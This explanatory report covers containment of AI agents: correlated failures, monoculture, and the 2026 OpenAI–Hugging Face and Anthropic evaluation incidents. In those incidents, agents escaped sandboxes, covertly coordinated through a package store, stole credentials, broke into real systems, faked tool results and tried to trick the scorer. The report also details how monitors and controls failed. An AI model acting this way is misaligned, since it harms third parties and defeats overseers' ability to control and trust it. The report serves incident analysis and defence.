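Xie and colleagues also simulated attacks by inserting false claims through ordinary messages. Plain claims rarely corrupted the final result, but claims disguised as legitimate did so in 77% to 100% of runs in five of the six frameworks and in 32% to 52% in the other.

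Their defence splits each message into claims and compares them with claims the system has already confirmed. It blocks any claim that contradicts a confirmed one and returns it to the sender for correction. Depending on the setting, it either lets new claims through with a warning label or checks them more fully. The table shows averages across three frameworks, including runs with disguised claims.

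| Defence | Usable, uncorrupted results | Tokens per such result | Time per such result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own output | 32% | 12,749 | 92 seconds |
| Screening, new claims only labelled | 88% | 21,227 | 150 seconds |
| Screening, new claims from central agents checked | 91% | 30,844 | 180 seconds |
| Screening, all new claims checked | 93% | 57,610 | 218 seconds |
| An existing guardrail that judges whole messages | 11% | 19,902 | 99 seconds |
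| A guard on which agent may pass work to which | 16% | 13,323 | 65 seconds |

The last two defences kept the error out of more than three quarters of the results, but mostly because they left no usable result. Blocking was essential. When the researchers removed it but kept the screening, only 3.1% of results were free of the error, compared with 2.2% without any defence.

One type of disguised claim did more damage than the averages suggest. In one star framework, it corrupted 23% of the results even under the strictest setting. The checker could also consult a knowledge base that the researchers had built. The invoice company has something similar in its supplier register and contracts, but a company that uses agents for open-ended research may have nothing reliable to check claims against.

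Early correction also saves work. In a software-writing chain, correcting the error at step 2 left one round of contaminated work, while waiting until step 6 left an average of 3.9 rounds.

### OpenClaw and Moltbook

In early 2026, two products showed how a single weakness can expose many agents at once. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers. Moltbook is a social network where such agents post and reply to each other.

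*From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) reports that the security firm SecurityScorecard found more than 15,200 OpenClaw control panels reachable from the internet. They were exposed because thousands of people had not changed a default setting that accepted connections from any network. SecurityScorecard also reported a flaw, rated 8.8 out of 10, that could let an attacker run code on the owner's computer after one click.

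Moltbook kept its agents' credentials in one place. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security firm Wiz that an exposed Moltbook database revealed millions of API keys, which are credentials for programs. Owners who had secured their own computers could still have lost control of their agents' accounts. The finding shows how many keys were exposed, not how many agents were taken over.

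Failures could also spread through agents' messages. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) examined 39,026 posts by 14,490 agents. According to the review that reported the exposed panels, 18.4% of the posts contained language that encouraged action. Other agents often replied to such posts to enforce norms. This suggests some resistance, but a reply doesn't show whether any agent had already followed the post.

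### Why the average says little about the worst day

Suppose agents around the world attempt 100 million tasks a day, and one task in a million fails seriously. That makes 100 serious failures a day on average. The invoice company, with 500 tasks a day, would see one about every five and a half years.

If the failures are independent, the daily total has a standard deviation of about 10, so nearly every day has between 70 and 130 failures. A vendor with enough staff to investigate 150 failures a day would almost never fall behind.

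Now suppose all the failures share a cause, such as a bad update, that occurs on one day in 1,000 and makes one task in 1,000 fail that day. The average is still 100 failures a day, but 999 days have none and one day has 100,000. The table also includes a rarer cause that makes one task in 100 fail.

| Pattern | Average per day | Typical day | Bad day | Chance of a year without any failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
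| Independent failures | 100 | About 100 | About 140, the worst in ten years | Practically zero |
| Shared cause, one day in 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100,000 | 69% |
| Shared cause, one day in 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 1 million | 96% |

A vendor facing either shared cause would probably see no failures in its first year, and might take that as evidence that its agents were safer than agents that fail independently. If the shared cause then produced 100,000 failures in one day, the vendor's staff would need almost two years to investigate them at 150 a day.

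Very little correlation is enough to produce this. If *N* tasks each fail with a small probability *p*, and *r* is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the daily total is approximately:

*N* × *p* × (1 + (*N* − 1) × *r*)

With 100 million tasks, a correlation of 0.000001 between tasks increases the standard deviation from 10 to about 100. The one-day-in-1,000 pattern corresponds to a correlation of 0.001 and a standard deviation of about 3,200. Nobody would notice correlations this small by comparing pairs of tasks, so a deployer has to look for shared causes directly.

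### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers use the phrase "algorithmic monoculture" to describe many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field contains the same variety.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock. In their model, two firms each hire one candidate, in random order. Each firm can use its own ranking or a shared, somewhat more accurate algorithm. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm uses its own ranking instead, it gets its first choice whenever the two rankings disagree about the best candidate, and under the model's conditions that person is better on average than a second choice.

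A small gain in accuracy may therefore not make up for the loss of independence. But using the algorithm can still be each firm's best option whatever the other does. Both firms then adopt it, and both make worse hires on average than if neither had.

The result concerns competition for candidates, so it doesn't transfer directly to agents that pay invoices. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. The original farming analogy is more relevant to containment. Each company may sensibly choose the best model available, but the companies then all depend on the same model and are exposed to the same weaknesses.

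### How often different models fail together

Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

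Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If this pattern has continued, today's best models may be less independent of each other than the ones in the study.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, although some of the answers may have been in the training data. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), agents using the same model had errors that correlated at about 0.68. The effective number of independent forecasters among *n* agents is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*), where *r* is the correlation between their errors, so ten such agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. As a group they were right 67.6% of the time, no better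 than one agent alone (70.2%).

These measurements depend on how often independent models would be expected to agree. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models may agree on wrong answers partly because some questions are difficult for all of them. A baseline that accounts for difficulty will therefore show less excess agreement. Wrong answers to exam questions also differ from deployment failures, such as following an injected instruction.

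Even so, the invoice company shouldn't multiply the models' error rates when it uses a second model as a reviewer. If each model misses 10% of bad payments and their misses are independent, 1% of bad payments get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.6, 6.4% get past both. A fixed rule that compares the amount with the contract price is less likely to miss the same payments as the models.

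### The outages of 3 September 2026

Providers can also fail together without an attacker. On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages within a few hours. Outages are common, but *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called it unusual for all three to go down at once.

According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, Anthropic's errors began at about 13:23 UTC and Grok's at 13:30. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the end of Anthropic's outage as 16:16, while some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. A routing error at OpenAI blocked some users from 14:43 to 15:17, followed by another period of errors. Between 14:43 and 15:17, a customer with accounts at all three companies might have had no working model.

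Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, attributed its outage to its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic is a major compute partner. Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that Anthropic rents the Colossus 1 data centre from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. ITPro adds that the deal covers all the centre's capacity, but Anthropic also uses other companies' infrastructure. Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue" without naming a supplier, and nobody has confirmed a common cause.

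ITPro also reports that users suggested people had overloaded OpenAI by switching to it when Claude and Grok failed. OpenAI's explanation of a routing error doesn't support this, but any backup that many customers share could be overloaded this way. A provider with enough capacity for its own customers may not have enough for its competitors' customers as well.

For the invoice company, an outage as long as Anthropic's would delay about 180 invoices, which is a nuisance. It would be more serious if the model that reviews payments failed while the payment agent, which runs on another provider, kept working. The payment system should then hold payments until the review model is working again.

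### Limiting the spread, and what it costs

No single remedy covers all the routes, and each one makes the agents less convenient or more expensive to run.

| Remedy | What it limits | Main cost | What can still spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate memory and data for each customer or task | False notes, injected text and leaks | Agents cannot reuse what others have learned | Flaws in the common model or software |
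| Separate credentials | Theft or misuse of one token | More accounts to issue, renew and revoke | Theft from a store that holds all the credentials |
| Rate and spending limits | The size of a failure before someone intervenes | Delays at busy times | Failures that need only one action, such as a leak |
| Staged updates | Faulty new versions | Slower fixes, and two versions to support | Faults that appear only after the last stage |
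| A second provider | Outages and faults at one provider | A second contract, and tests of both models | Faults that both providers share |

Partitioning works best when the partitions share as little as possible. Suppose a vendor divides its customers into 100 equal groups, each with its own memory, credentials and databases. A cause that would have produced 100,000 failures produces 1,000 if it stays within one group. But if all 100 groups install the same faulty package, the total is still 100,000. Separation also weakens security in one way, because a warning about a fraudster in one group no longer reaches the other 99 automatically.

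Limits need to apply to all the agents together as well as to each one. If failures would otherwise reach 100,000 spread evenly over a day, a vendor that pauses the product after the first 1,000 stops them within 15 minutes, provided it can recognise them as failures. But a false alarm would then cause the kind of shared outage the vendor wanted to prevent, unless the vendor paused only the affected group. Limits can also delay legitimate payments. For the invoice company, a limit of 600 payments a day is generous in an ordinary week, but if 1,500 invoices arrive at the end of the month, 900 have to wait.

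Releasing updates in stages limits the damage from a faulty version but delays security fixes. Suppose a vendor's customers run 100 million tasks a day, and a new version makes one task in 1,000 fail. If the vendor gives it to only 1% of customers for the first day, about 1,000 tasks fail that day instead of 100,000. But if the full release takes a week, the last customers wait a week for any security fix it contains. A vendor could use shorter stages for urgent fixes and accept a higher risk of a faulty update. Customers should also ask whether they can stay on a specific version of the model, because a provider that changes it for everyone at once prevents customers from staging the change themselves.

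The value of a second provider depends on how often both fail together. If each is unavailable 1% of the time, a company with one provider loses about 88 hours of service a year. With two providers that fail independently, it loses less than an hour. If a tenth of each provider's downtime coincides with the other's, it loses nearly nine hours. Before paying for a backup, a company should therefore ask both providers which data centres and cloud services they rely on. It should also run its security tests on the second model, which may respond differently to injected text. The second provider will also receive the company's documents.

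A customer-service line that has to answer within minutes may justify that expense. The invoice company can probably let its invoices wait and have a clerk pay the few due that day.

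## How successive controls failed in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI had restricted the agents' network access, isolated their code and monitored its research systems, but these controls did not stop the agents from reaching Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the intrusion as the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified from its models.

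The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string as proof. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to work with other agents, and never meant to release. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

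To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in its products. Each agent worked in its own container without direct internet access, but it could install software through Artifactory, a JFrog package store that OpenAI hosted itself. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI called this environment "highly isolated".

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
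|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents in the package store | None |
| 27 June | Monitoring flags suspicious activity in the research network | On-call staff advise that the run can continue |
| 4 July | The agents' activity causes an outage of the store | OpenAI takes the store offline on 5 July and rebuilds it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations | |
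| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and removes the intruder |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing who caused it | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face the next day, as a customer |
| 19 July | Monitoring flags unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI begins stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach | OpenAI informs Hugging Face and blocks the evaluation from running |

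### The shared package-store credential

OpenAI gave many research workloads the same credential for the store so that agents could fetch software packages. The credential also let agents leave text there without exploiting a software flaw. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own. In Lampson's terms, the store had become a storage channel between agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart.

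On 26 June, agents used the shared credential and a previously unknown flaw in the store to gain administrator rights, then created their own administrator accounts. Any workload that held the credential could therefore have exploited the flaw to take control of the store.

The first signal came around 26 May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) counts this among several chances OpenAI missed. OpenAI describes no change to the credential until 5 and 6 July, when responders removed it from new workloads. By 8 July, agents had found another way to leave messages in the rebuilt store.

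Separate credentials alone would not have closed the channel, because agents could still see traces of each other's requests in the store.

### The store as a path to the internet

The store was meant to keep agents off the public internet, but it needed internet access to fetch packages. On 8 May, an agent tried and failed to use this access for something other than packages, but by 26 May agents had succeeded.

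The alert on 27 June led responders to an ExploitGym run. They saw that its agents were using the store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required. This was two weeks before the breach of Hugging Face. The monitoring had worked and the responders had found the main problem, so the failure lay in judging that the run could continue. OpenAI adds that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered.

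After the outage on 4 July, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and programs that the agents had installed. They preserved the store's data as evidence, blocked the routes the agents had used and reported the flaw to JFrog. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

The repair stopped three early attempts to reach outside sites, but an agent reached a public website at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt store came online. OpenAI had closed specific routes and then restarted the same kind of evaluation with a store that could still reach the internet.

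Rebuilding the store also did not change what the model had learned. According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI began training the persistent research model on 11 June, when the first message board already existed. OpenAI confirms that the agents behind the second board had trained during that period. They may have learned to look in the store for help from other agents, and wiping its contents would not remove that habit.

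### Host isolation

The sandbox should have isolated each agent's code from the virtual machine running it. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of their virtual machines. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the second agent's attempt to reach the internet directly, so the agent went through the store instead. OpenAI reports no alert from either escape.

Isolation failed more seriously on 19 July, when agents used a recent but publicly known kernel flaw to move from the store's own container to the machine running it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they eventually gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. This activity played no part in the Hugging Face breach, but it triggered the alert that led OpenAI to discover its own role in that breach.

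The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. They also took control of the host machine and created another administrator account. If OpenAI had been able to shut everything down within half an hour of the alert, it would have prevented all three.

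In a separate run that day, agents using a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to create a new administrator credential. OpenAI had not yet discovered that theft, so the key still worked.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 areas of the store used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. It then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July.

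### Exposed third-party credentials

Hugging Face, like most online services, relies on its users to keep their access tokens secret. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working tokens in a public dataset. The tokens let anyone who had them add content to Hugging Face, and the agent posted them on the message board for others to use.

The agents also found a leaked credential for an account at another service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and used the account to store stolen credentials and other material. At the cloud provider Modal, they took over a customer's application that required no login. They used it as their base for attacking Hugging Face.

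These credentials belonged to third parties, so OpenAI could not have included them when mapping what its agents could reach, and it could not revoke them. Its only way to prevent their use was to keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI's timeline shows no alert at the company when agents found or used the tokens in July. An agent had already used an exposed Hugging Face token on 13 May, and others found six more on 26 May, although OpenAI has no evidence connecting the 26 May episode with the July breach.

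### Hugging Face's internal permissions

Hugging Face runs programs called workers that process the datasets people upload and should treat them as data. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), weaknesses in this process let a malicious dataset run code on a worker.

A compromised worker should have exposed little beyond its own task, but in under 13 hours the agents went from one worker to administrative access across several clusters, which are groups of machines that run software together. They ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

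Broad permissions and stored credentials extended the agent's access. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, citing Hugging Face's account, reports that one component's identity could start programs anywhere in its cluster. A single stored record held 136 keys. Another credential was valid across clusters and gave the agent administrator rights on two of them within one second.

*Every credential was a read*, by the security vendor Delinea, counts 12 steps by which the agents gained access. In ten of them, the agents read something already stored in Hugging Face's systems, and in the other two they created tokens from it. The count leaves out thousands of other actions, including the original break-in, but it suggests that narrower permissions would have slowed the agents even after they had found a previously unknown flaw.

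One of the stolen keys was for a private network that Hugging Face ran with software from Tailscale. Tailscale (2026) reports that the intruder used the key to add 181 machines to the network. The key was valid, so the network treated these machines as legitimate. Tailscale found no flaw in its product but said it should have been able to prevent this anyway.

#### Detection and response at Hugging Face

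Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses a language model to sort security signals and look for connections between them. The agents had moved through its clusters over a weekend. Afterwards, the company changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the response had been slower than it wanted. It also closed the routes into the workers, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the breach to the police.

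Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of more than 160 an hour (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). It used other language models to analyse the records, which took hours rather than the days it would normally take.

Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their providers' safeguards blocked the work because the records contained real attack code. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the records from reaching another company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident.

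On 16 July, Hugging Face did not yet know whether the intruder had reached customers' data. It published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July and later corrected parts of it (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). According to the reconstruction, the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with hacking benchmarks. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets.

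### How OpenAI learned of its role

OpenAI learned of the breach from Hugging Face's public notice. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

On 20 July, while investigating the previous day's alert, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from the Organization 1 account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after the breach. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also seen the network name of OpenAI's package store and the same outside account.

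Sixty-nine days had passed since the first message on 12 May. OpenAI made the connection a week after the compromise ended and needed Hugging Face's records to confirm it.

### Controls that held

Some permissions worked as intended. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent obtained a Hugging Face worker's temporary credentials and used them to read information about that worker and its machine. The cluster denied the agent's requests to list more of the cluster's contents and to read stored secrets. Agents also proposed a change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and triggered its automated tests, but the change never reached production.

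Modal says the agents did not compromise its platform or its isolation. They had full control inside the customer's container but, by this account, never escaped it. OpenAI relays the statement without supporting evidence, but nothing in OpenAI's timeline contradicts it. The container could still reach the internet, so isolation protected Modal's other customers but not Hugging Face.

The main record of the agents' actions also seems to have survived. Many agents aimed to hide evidence of cheating from the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found faked tool results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (the 7% mentioned earlier). All the fakes they found were small, obvious tests. They saw no agent successfully rewrite its earlier history, but could not rule out subtler changes.

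In one case, OpenAI may just have been lucky. Agents replaced a trusted component in the package store with one they controlled, but OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the replacement.

Attack activity also fell for reasons unrelated to any security control. By the morning of 12 July, many agents' runs had ended, including the runs of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The agents had also found little that would help them trick the scorer. Limits on how long an agent could run therefore reduced the activity a week before anyone at OpenAI intervened.

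### Why so many agents took part

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved in OpenAI's evaluations. These 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the required way. An agent given an impossible task and a large budget could spend days looking for another way to succeed.

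About 1,200 agents used the second message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined quickly. Many understood that the attack was out of scope and unethical but reasoned that it would help the group.

The task instructions told each agent to use only one specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. This did not stop the agents, which discussed the rule at length while trying to get around it. OpenAI also found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded models for probing the systems around them or for obtaining answers in unintended ways. Such behaviour became more common during one training run that contributed to the research model.

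Hugging Face inferred from its logs that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the secret strings, but wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any string obtained by cheating. The agents' reasoning is better evidence of their aim than the logs, but in both accounts they were trying to cheat on a test.

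### Scope of the METR and Redwood investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents' behaviour, reasoning and cooperation. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The investigation therefore provides little information about the messages in May and doesn't cover the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July.

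By agreement with OpenAI, the investigators did not examine:

- how well the safeguards worked
- how far the security compromise extended
- how OpenAI conducted its own investigation, or whether its planned fixes were adequate
- how the behaviour had arisen in training

They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not confirm its claims. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, and they used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

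Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read most of them, although the same model had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The investigators found no deliberate deception but were not confident that they would have caught it.

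The counts of messages and participants are probably close to correct, because the investigators traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them. The accounts of motives are less certain.

### Would production safeguards have prevented it?

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its products would have caught the behaviour or made it much rarer. It tested several of them after the incident:

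- The classifiers for dangerous hacking requests would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym outputs as unsafe.
- With a production harness and its standing instructions, the tendency to attack out-of-scope systems could fall to less than 1% of its previous level.
- An automated reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the runs tested.

The classifier result is plausible but settles little, because ExploitGym asks agents to write attacks, and a classifier that detects hacking would also flag an agent that followed the rules. OpenAI turned the classifiers off for that reason and would have to turn them off again to measure the same ability.

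The hundredfold reduction is less impressive because OpenAI has not published the details. It calls the experiments preliminary and gives neither the number of runs nor the original rate. Its report attributes the result to ChatGPT's harness in one place and to the harness of Codex, its coding agent, in another. If the reduction applied equally to the 700 attackers, about seven would remain. Seven might be too few to sustain a message board, but a single agent found the 14 Hugging Face tokens and shared them with the others.

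The reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions but not all of them, and those actions came from an attack that OpenAI had already studied. Codex's reviewer did badly in Yang and colleagues' tests, where users had not stated the limits. It would probably have done better in this incident, because ExploitGym's instructions stated the limits and breaking into another company is easy to recognise as wrong.

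At the time of the incident, OpenAI had not yet widely applied its monitoring of the reasoning that models write before they act to research workloads. It says the expanded system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* agrees that reasonable monitoring would have caught the activity, but objects that catching symptoms is different from making a model less inclined to misbehave.

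An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June, OpenAI had an alert, a correct diagnosis and two weeks to act, but the run continued. OpenAI has since told responders to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This addresses the failure to act more directly than better detection would.

The METR and Redwood investigation can't support or refute any of these claims, because it did not examine safeguards. Production safeguards would plausibly have prevented much of the attack, since the agents discussed their plans openly and took thousands of visible actions. But researchers warn that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). OpenAI's customers do get production safeguards, but the tests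 show only how those safeguards handle an attack whose details OpenAI already knew.

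## Testing whether the containment holds

OpenAI tested its production safeguards against the Hugging Face attack only after it had happened. The invoice company can test its controls before it connects the agent to the payment system. It needs to check that the running system matches the design, that each layer still holds when another fails, and that shutdown and recovery work. The table gives some examples.

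| Question | Test | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox really offline? | A script inside it tries to contact a site the company controls | The connection fails and an alert arrives |
| Can the agent's account only prepare payments? | A clerk uses its credential to try to release one cent | The payment system refuses |
| Do the payment rules hold if the model is hijacked? | A script takes the model's place and requests a payment to an unregistered account | The payment system refuses |
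| Does shutdown work? | Staff revoke the credentials during a trial run that has left a scheduled job behind | No further request succeeds, and staff find the job |
| Does recovery work? | Staff restore last night's records to a copy of the system | Nobody can pay today's invoices twice |

None of these tests needs a misbehaving model. A script or a clerk can make the worst request directly.

### Anthropic's unsealed test environments

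Two days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviews 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest incidents were in April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

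In each run, Claude had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt said that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the exercises. Neither company knew this. The models used this open route, and a correction to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* notes that, by Anthropic's account, they did not "escape".

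One test request would have revealed the direct internet connection in the exercise that Claude Opus 4.7 was attempting. The same request might have missed the connection in another exercise, where an internal research model reached the internet through the machines it was supposed to attack. A configuration check therefore has to cover every machine the agent might take over, as well as the one it starts on.

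The second mistake in the Opus 4.7 exercise was that its fictional target company had the same name as a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that Irregular usually checks such names but missed this one because the site was not widely known. Even a correct check can go out of date when someone registers a new domain, so Irregular now says that exercises need revalidating before each run. It typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, which can't leave much time for checking. The incident involved models from several of Irregular's customers, and CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol among the models in the affected tests.

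### How the models responded to real targets

The three Claude models behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real.

Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the six runs. It failed to reach its simulated target, found the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but that was never why it stopped. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

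Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and credentials leaked from that system gave the model access to more of the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026.

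The exercise automatically shut down the machine that the internal research model was targeting. The model then scanned roughly 9,000 other machines and broke into one company's application, but it stopped after concluding that this target was real.

Only the newest of the three models stopped. Anthropic said this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned against drawing conclusions because the three incidents were not a controlled comparison. Its later tests support the warning. Researchers restarted the research model from the point where it had recognised the real company and let it take up to ten more actions. It backed off in only 5.5% of these repeats, so the original outcome may have been luck. Anthropic conceded in September that it should not have made such strong claims in July about what its models believed.

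### Testing each layer without the others

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of containment, the environment's configuration. When that layer failed, little remained except the model's own restraint.

Anthropic later tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents. Claude Code's auto-mode classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. The last figure may be low because the classifier had instructions not to block the intended activities of such exercises.

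A different monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning from the transcript, the figure rose to about 50%. The reasoning had wrongly described the environment as simulated, and the monitor had relied on that description. The same false belief caused both the model's judgment and the monitor to fail, although they had seemed to be separate layers. If the invoice company has a second model review payments, the company should test that model once with a false explanation from the agent and once with no explanation.

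Instructions also need testing over long runs. When researchers inserted a reminder of which systems Mythos 5 was allowed to touch, the model stopped in 90% of repeats if the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% if three of its own turns followed. Irregular found that its incidents usually began late, often hundreds of turns into a run. A ten-minute trial of the invoice agent could therefore miss a failure that appears after several hours.

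Anthropic now asks outside evaluators who test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to take several precautions:

- Before every evaluation, they verify that the sandbox is sealed.
- They have the model under test try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- They confirm that the task has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task often looks for one outside the permitted scope.
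- They write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment that may be false.
- They monitor each run as it happens and end it if the model goes beyond its scope.

These checks address a continuing problem. After the incidents, Anthropic found that models had used other sandbox misconfigurations in its internal evaluations, although none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

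### Testing shutdown and recovery

In a fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task. The stop command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, but it also broke into a third party's machine and read someone's personal information.

A working way to end the task might have prevented this. In one experiment, researchers told the internal research model that it could end an impossible task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. It ended the task in every repeat, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The invoice agent needs a way to return an invoice it cannot process, and the company should check that returned invoices reach a clerk.

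A shutdown test should also measure how long the shutdown takes, since the agent can keep acting until its access ends. The company can test its backup without putting live payments at risk by restoring a separate copy of its records and comparing it with the bank's records.

### Why a failure rate needs its conditions

Six failures in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. The UK AI Security Institute's test, in which agents acted against real people and organisations, had ten failures in 122 runs, or about one in 12. The second rate is nearly 2,000 times the first, but the comparison is weak evidence of which models or organisations are safer.

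| | Anthropic's July review | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| **Tasks** | Many cybersecurity evaluations | One challenge on two simulated networks |
| **Models** | Claude models only | Seven models, including some from Anthropic and OpenAI |
| **Internet access** | Possible in the runs reviewed, but not intended in the affected ones | Open on purpose |
| **What counted as a failure** | Breaking into a real organisation's systems | Any unsanctioned action on the real internet |

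The rate also depends on which runs are included. Anthropic's July review had missed a set of transcripts, including the one from January, and adding them brought the total to seven runs. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, many of them from work unrelated to hacking, and found no other incidents of similar severity. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, almost 3,000 times lower than the July figure, even though the models had not become any safer.

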